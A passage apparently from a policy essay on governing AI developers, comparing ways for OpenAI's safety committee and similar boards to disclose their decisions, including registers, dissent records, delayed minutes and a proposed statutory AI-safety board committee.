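- how OpenAI would honour its charter's promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first
- whether the Foundation's control and the SSC's rights would survive a sale of shares to the public
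- how the PBC's board decides which directors are independent

Only the second, fourth and fifth topics would tell the public much about what directors have done. A register could cover the second and fourth. OpenAI's lawyers have reason to object to the fourth while California is suing the company over the Hugging Face attack, because a statement of what the SSC knew could become evidence. The state can probably obtain those facts anyway. Still, a company might reasonably wait for such a case to end before publishing its own account, provided it commits in advance to a date or event for publication.

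*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes that states amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety. They would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and consult experts inside and outside the company. The committee would be modeled on the audit committee that listed companies already have to maintain.

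Fan and Nguyen concede that this would cost young companies money they need to build models, but argue that the danger is serious enough to justify it. That argument is more convincing for a developer worth billions than for one with twenty employees, so a legislature might set a threshold by computing power or revenue. Independence could be a harder problem, because many experts in AI safety have worked for one of the large developers or hold shares in one, and a law that excluded them all might leave few candidates.

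The proposal would also do little for outsiders on its own. The committee would study AI's risks and benefits "to the corporation", which is narrower than the SSC's duty to consider only OpenAI's mission. It would have no duty to publish what it discussed, though legislators could add one. The rules that Fan and Nguyen take as their model already require listed companies to describe how their nominating committees choose candidates, so requiring a description of how a safety committee reviews a release would be a modest step.

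A more informal idea, raised in online discussions of AI governance, is for companies to encourage directors, executives and staff to write regularly in public about safety, including their disagreements over important policies. This would cost little, and readers would get a director's own words instead of a committee's. It would also expose directors to pressure. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a paper that compared the company's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to press accounts, Altman reprimanded her, told colleagues in an email that any criticism from a director carries a lot of weight, and then sought her removal.

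Altman had a point about the weight a director's article carries. Investors, regulators and plaintiffs would study it, and a director who discussed an unreleased model might break her duty of confidentiality or securities law. Those problems are much smaller if she writes only about general policy, such as whether the company should let outside testers choose their own tests. But a director who can lose her seat for writing will probably write something bland or nothing at all, so encouraging directors to write will do little without some protection against removal.

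### The five designs compared

In the table below, "E" marks entries based at least partly on evidence from another field, and "J" marks judgements. The evidence on candour comes mainly from studies of the Federal Reserve, including work by Hansen and colleagues.

| Design | Reasons given | Candour loss | Security | Competitive cost | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of reasons | The committee's agreed reasons (E: Bank of England) | Low, since the discussion stays private (J) | Low risk after editing (J) | Moderate, because it admits weaknesses at launch (J) | Easy; the text can omit the real reason (J) |
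| Register | Almost none (J) | Low, though requests may become informal (J) | Very low risk (J) | Low if unreleased models stay unnamed (J) | Moderate; managers can withdraw a model first (J) |
| Votes and dissents | Individual reasons, at least from dissenters (E: NRC) | Moderate, and less if names come later (J) | Low risk after editing (E: NRC votes on cyber security) | Low to moderate (J) | Moderate; Federal Reserve members often objected aloud, then voted in favour (E) |
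| Delayed minutes or transcripts | The fullest account, but late (E: Bank of England's Court) | High for transcripts, with fewer questions and less dissent (E); lower for minutes (J) | Low risk if redaction is careful (J) | Low after two years, except for training methods (J) | Easy on a small board, where members can talk beforehand (J) |
| Open policy session, closed model session | General principles only (J) | High in the open part, low in the closed part (J) | Very low risk (J) | Low to moderate, since rivals also hear the policy (J) | Easy; the committee can close any awkward session (J) |

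The column on competitive cost has no "E" because none of the precedents involves a company whose rivals would read the record. This is the biggest gap in the evidence. A developer could help fill it by trying one of the cheaper designs for a year and reporting whether it lost any customers.

The entries also describe each design on its own, but some would work better together. Larch's committee could write a vague statement on the day of release and expect nobody to challenge it. But if the members knew that their minutes would be published two years later, they would have more reason to mention the dissent in the statement, because readers could eventually compare it with the minutes.
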